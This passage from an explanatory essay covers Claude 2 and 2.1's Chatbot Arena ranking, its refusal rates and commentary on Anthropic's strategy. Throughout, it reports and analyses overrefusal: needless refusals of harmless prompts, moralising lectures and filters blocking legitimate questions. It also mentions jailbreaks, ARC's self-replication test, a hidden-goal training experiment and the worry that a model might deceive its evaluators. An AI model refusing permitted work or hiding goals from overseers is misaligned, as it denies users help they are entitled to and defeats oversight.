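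Refusals could have produced a gap of this kind fairly easily. Imagine two models that are equally good whenever both answer, and suppose that the newer one also refuses a share f of prompts that the older one answers, losing the vote each time. The older model then wins:

f + (1 − f) ÷ 2 = ½ + f ÷ 2

An f of only 8% is enough to produce 54%, or a lead of 28 points. Most of the extra refusals would have to concern harmless or borderline prompts, because a moderation tool flagged only 3% of requests on the site as unsafe. Even if the older model answered all of the flagged requests and the newer one answered none, the gap would be about 10 points. The site's largest topics include wordplay, poetry, recipes and help with emails, which a safety-trained model should seldom refuse, though Gizmodo did report refusals of poetry.

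It is less clear that each new version refused more than the last, because the OR-Bench results cover Claude 2.1 but not Claude 2.0 or Claude 1. Anthropic changed little in Claude 2.1 apart from its features and honesty, so the change most likely to have lost it votes against Claude 2.0 is that it was more willing to admit uncertainty.

Voters may well have punished that. Chiang and colleagues asked graduate students to re-judge 160 comparisons and check the facts, which took three to five minutes per comparison. The students agreed with the site's voters in 73% to 83% of cases and with each other in 79% to 90%. Chiang and colleagues attributed most of the difference to voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors. Someone who does not check the facts will tend to prefer a confident wrong answer to "I'm not sure".

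This explanation does not work as well for the step from Claude 1 to Claude 2.0, because Anthropic's raters found Claude 2 more helpful than Claude 1.3. Those raters were following Anthropic's instructions, while the Arena's voters are mostly hobbyists and researchers who ask whatever they like. These voters may have disliked the new model's refusals, or its style. The overall ratings don't separate the two, but recomputing them without the comparisons in which a model refused would show how much the refusals mattered.

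The Arena also measures helpfulness but not safety, as Chiang and colleagues acknowledge. A model loses votes for refusing dangerous requests just as it does for refusing harmless ones. The low ranking is good evidence that people on the site liked Claude 2.1 less than Claude 1, but not that it was less capable.

### Refusals in 2026

Later Claude models refused less on the same tests, as the OR-Bench figure for Claude 3.5 Sonnet shows. By 2026, many complaints concerned separate filters that screen prompts before the model receives them. Anthropic already had a milder system in March 2024. When its software flagged a prompt as breaking the usage policy, it instructed the model to answer more cautiously or, in severe cases, blocked the answer.

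The newsletter The Batch described the stricter version in *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article about Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in 2026. Filters checked every prompt for questions about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or the engineering of AI models. In Anthropic's apps, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered the flagged prompts. Developers using the API got a refusal unless they had turned on this fallback.

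Artificial Analysis, an independent tester of AI models, found that the weaker fallback model was used on about 8% of its test tasks. Another tester, Vals AI, reported refusals on nearly all of its biology and cybersecurity questions. On a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93% with the fallback and 56% when Vals AI counted refusals as failures.

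## What commentators made of Anthropic's strategy

Commentators in 2023 asked why a company founded on fear of advanced AI was selling models that competed with ChatGPT, and whether its caution was driving users away. Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at The New York Times, spent several weeks inside the company before it released Claude 2. His report, *Anthropic's Claude Is Competing With ChatGPT. Even Its Builders Fear AI* (2023), describes a staff of 160 who talked constantly about catastrophe. One employee estimated a 20% chance that a rogue AI would destroy humanity within ten years. Anthropic had built a version of Claude months before ChatGPT came out, but kept it from the public for fear of misuse.

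Yet a leaked fundraising document suggested that the company wanted up to $5 billion to train a model ten times as capable as the best available at the time. Percy Liang, a computer scientist at Stanford, told Roose that a developer who truly believes language models pose an existential risk should stop building more advanced ones. Other sceptics suspected AI companies of exaggerating the danger to advertise their products.

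Roose found that Claude worked about as well as ChatGPT and Google's chatbot Bard, with slightly stronger guardrails. He also found it "unusually jumpy", and it lectured him about his morals whenever it refused a request. He objected to its tone but accepted that Claude could be right to refuse. He had been trying to bait it into misbehaving, so these were not cases of overrefusal.

### Anthropic's case for building frontier models

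Anthropic's founders first considered doing safety research on other companies' models, but decided they needed powerful models of their own, which would require hundreds of millions of dollars for processors. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, told the news site Vox that safety research was "very, very bottlenecked" by the need to experiment on frontier models, the most capable of their time.

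Dario Amodei, the chief executive, gave Roose three arguments. The practical one was that researchers have to build advanced models to study their dangers, and have to release them if the public is to use safe ones. The case for release works only if people choose Claude. By Amodei's argument, overrefusal was a safety problem as well as a commercial one, because a user who left Claude 2.1 for a less careful competitor when it wouldn't help with a novel gained nothing from Anthropic's safety work.

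Amodei also argued that some discoveries make models both more dangerous and easier to make safe. Constitutional AI is a fair example, because a model has to understand language well before it can judge an answer against a written principle. But the example does not show that safety methods will improve as fast as the dangers grow.

His third argument, a moral one, was that if everyone of good conscience refused to build AI, only people without scruples would build it. Roose found this the least convincing, partly because it depends on Anthropic's motives staying pure when safety starts to hurt its competitive position. The founders had left OpenAI because they thought its mission had drifted in this way. The argument also leaves open how fast a conscientious company should go.

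Anthropic hoped its example would change how companies competed. Ben Mann, a co-founder, told Roose he wanted them to compete over whose model was safest.

### Mowshowitz on Claude 2

Zvi Mowshowitz assessed Claude 2 from its model card in his weekly commentary in July 2023, before he had used the model. He called it a modest improvement on Claude 1.3, with substantial gains in coding, though it was still behind GPT-4 there. He roughly guessed the gain at "between 0.1 and 0.2 GPTs", where one GPT is the step from one numbered GPT model to the next.

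The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, checked whether Claude 2 could copy itself and survive without human help, and found no such ability. Mowshowitz thought the test was useful, partly because it meant testing jailbreaks too. Most of the other alignment tests dealt with what he called mundane harms.

Mowshowitz distrusted the automated test of harmful prompts. A person had looked at the answers that the software flagged and found three false alarms. He asked whether anyone had read the answers to the other 324 prompts, since software that raises false alarms may also miss harmful answers. He wanted at least systematic spot checks, which would have taken little work. If staff had read 100 of those answers at random and found nothing harmful, they could have been about 95% confident that fewer than 3% of the 324 were harmful.

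Mowshowitz also suggested a way to find out why Claude 2 had become less accurate on the social bias test when the passage stated the answer. If Anthropic could force the model to answer, it would learn whether the model had been refusing or had become worse at reading. He counted refusals of this kind as a bug.

Users soon jailbroke Claude 2 with a fairly simple trick. Mowshowitz did not blame Anthropic for missing it, because nobody had yet built a language model that resists every jailbreak. ARC had passed the model because even a jailbroken Claude 2 would not be dangerous enough to matter, and had not assumed that jailbreaks were preventable. But Mowshowitz argued that a truly dangerous future system would have to resist every jailbreak. He thought it was still worth fixing jailbreaks as they were discovered, but that this would not make such a system safe because there would always be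 more.

### Mowshowitz on racing and trust

Later that month, Mowshowitz commented on Vox's profile of Anthropic in *Anthropic Observations*. The profile opens with an experiment by Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger, who was trying to train a version of Claude with the secondary goal of using the word "paperclip" as often as possible, to see whether RLHF would remove that goal. Hubinger expected the goal to survive, while Kaplan thought RLHF might remove it.

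Mowshowitz pointed out that researchers would learn more from RLHF failing on a 2023 model than from it succeeding. Failure would show that the method is inadequate, while success would show only that it works for now, because a more capable system may deceive its trainers in ways that a 2023 model cannot.

Mowshowitz thought this revealed a paradox central to the company. Anthropic held that older and weaker models were not good enough for serious alignment research. He asked why the best models of 2023 should be good enough, when they were also far weaker than the systems the research was meant to make safe. He expected present techniques to stop working at certain thresholds, for example when an AI becomes smarter than the people who evaluate its output, and every existing model was still below those thresholds. The strategy made sense to him if the aim was to align current systems or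 slightly better ones, but Anthropic aimed to build artificial general intelligence.

A reader replied that Anthropic would probably say that nobody knows in advance when a technique will stop working, and that it therefore keeps building frontier models and aligning each one. The reader added that this approach assumes developers can correct their mistakes as they go, an assumption Mowshowitz doubted.

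Claude 2.1 offers a little evidence for the reader's version, because customers noticed its needless refusals and Anthropic reduced them in Claude 3. But those mistakes were easy to see and correct, whereas Mowshowitz was worried about a model that hides its faults from its evaluators, or one whose first serious failure cannot be undone.

Mowshowitz had mixed views of the Long-Term Benefit Trust that Anthropic was setting up. Its members would hold no stake in the company and would eventually elect three of its five directors. He called setting it up a great move, but he was confident in only one of the five trustees, ARC's founder Paul Christiano, because he did not know the others. He also asked how much power the trust would have in a crisis, because Dario and Daniela Amodei both sat on the board and would need only one more vote to win, and the trust might act too slowly to stop anything.

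OpenAI soon gave an example of the danger. In November its board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, and Microsoft, the company's main investor, used its leverage to get him back. Mowshowitz argued in *AI #41* that the board had done its duty, since Altman had reportedly misled it for years, though the board might still have lost the struggle. By then Anthropic also had a large backer, Amazon, which had agreed in September to invest up to $4 billion for a minority stake.

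Mowshowitz also thought that Anthropic consistently failed to argue for regulation strong enough to matter, and he compared it unfavourably with Altman, who had publicly supported limits on training frontier models. He criticised Anthropic for not matching OpenAI's promise to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that came close to general intelligence first, and to help it instead. Amodei had championed that promise while he worked at OpenAI. If the reason was distrust of OpenAI, Mowshowitz wrote, that was exactly when the two companies most needed to cooperate.

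In September, Anthropic published a responsible scaling policy, which ties the training and release of stronger models to safety measures and commits the company to pause if it cannot meet them. In *On Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, Mowshowitz disliked the name and offered alternatives such as "Conditional Pause Commitments", which describes what the company has promised. He also quoted Oliver Habryka, who thought that people were confusing Anthropic's actual policy with a hypothetical ideal one.

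Even so, the Vox profile improved his opinion of Anthropic. He liked its openness with the reporter and its staff's evident worry about the technology. He even welcomed policy chief Jack Clark's admission that corporate incentives, including Anthropic's own, are "horrendously warped", because a company has to recognise that problem before it can plan for it.

### Claude 2.1 and the crisis at OpenAI

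Willison called having the longest context window of any major model one of Claude's key differentiators. Claude lost that lead to OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at the start of November and regained it about two weeks later with Claude 2.1.

Claude 2.1 came out four days after OpenAI dismissed Altman. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases its latest LLM Claude 2.1 as OpenAI self-destructs* suggested that the timing could be strategic. It cited reports that OpenAI's board had approached Amodei about a merger and that more than 100 OpenAI customers had asked about Anthropic's products. The crisis may have influenced the release date, but Anthropic could not have developed the model in four days. The reported inquiries also don't show how many customers switched. Altman soon returned to OpenAI, and Claude was not yet available in the European Union.

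Mowshowitz said little about Claude 2.1 in his December posts. He described the prompt that raised its needle score to 98% as an old trick. In *AI #42* he asked whether Claude was really getting worse, as the Chatbot Arena ratings implied. The ratings did not match his experience, since the only change he had noticed was the larger context window. He was more struck by GPT-4 Turbo's lead and by the fact that only OpenAI and Anthropic had beaten GPT-3.5 Turbo even slightly.

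### Whether Anthropic sped up the race

An anonymous post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Dear Anthropic people, please don't release Claude*, argued that the release would accelerate an arms race between Google and Microsoft. One reader replied that Anthropic was surely considering this already. Another disliked the post but wanted a more detailed version, because newcomers to AI safety tended to trust Anthropic by default.

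Anthropic's 2023 releases did not advance the frontier in general ability. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March, the same day Anthropic opened the first Claude to customers. Eight months later, the original GPT-4 was still rated 83 points above Claude 2.1, a gap that corresponds to winning about 62% of comparisons between them. GPT-4 Turbo led Claude 2.1 by 99 points, which corresponds to winning 64%.

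Refusals may explain part of the gap, but probably not most of it. If the two models were otherwise equal, Claude 2.1 would have had to refuse about 28% of the prompts that GPT-4 Turbo answered. That is hard to believe, because few requests on the site were unsafe.

Rivals also do not seem to have been chasing Claude. Mowshowitz assumed that Google had built Gemini Ultra, announced in December, to beat GPT-4 on benchmarks as quickly as possible. Some outsiders who had spoken with Amodei believed that Anthropic's policy was to study frontier models but release only second-best ones. Claude 2 and 2.1 were consistent with such a policy, though employees later said that Anthropic had never explicitly promised it.

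A company can still speed up a race without leading it. Dylan Matthews, who wrote the Vox profile, compared Anthropic to Pepsi. Coca-Cola sells more, he argued, but it would charge higher prices and innovate more slowly without Pepsi. The contest over context windows looks somewhat like this. Anthropic had already trained Claude 2 for a 200,000-token window but offered it only after OpenAI had passed 100,000. Anthropic had been working on recall in the meantime, so the timing suggests, but does not prove, that competition prompted the release.

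Mowshowitz was more concerned about the money. Anthropic told the public that it built frontier models for the sake of safety, but it told investors that whoever led the next generation could become impossible to catch. It sought $5 billion, mostly to build such models. Claude 2 mattered to the race more because it helped attract customers and investment for its successors than because of its own capabilities.

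In March 2024, Tom's Guide's *Claude takes the top spot in AI chatbot ranking* reported that one of those successors, Claude 3 Opus, had pushed GPT-4 into second place on Chatbot Arena for the first time. Willison, in *The king is dead*, welcomed the wider choice of suppliers and noted that it had taken a year for anyone to catch up with GPT-4.
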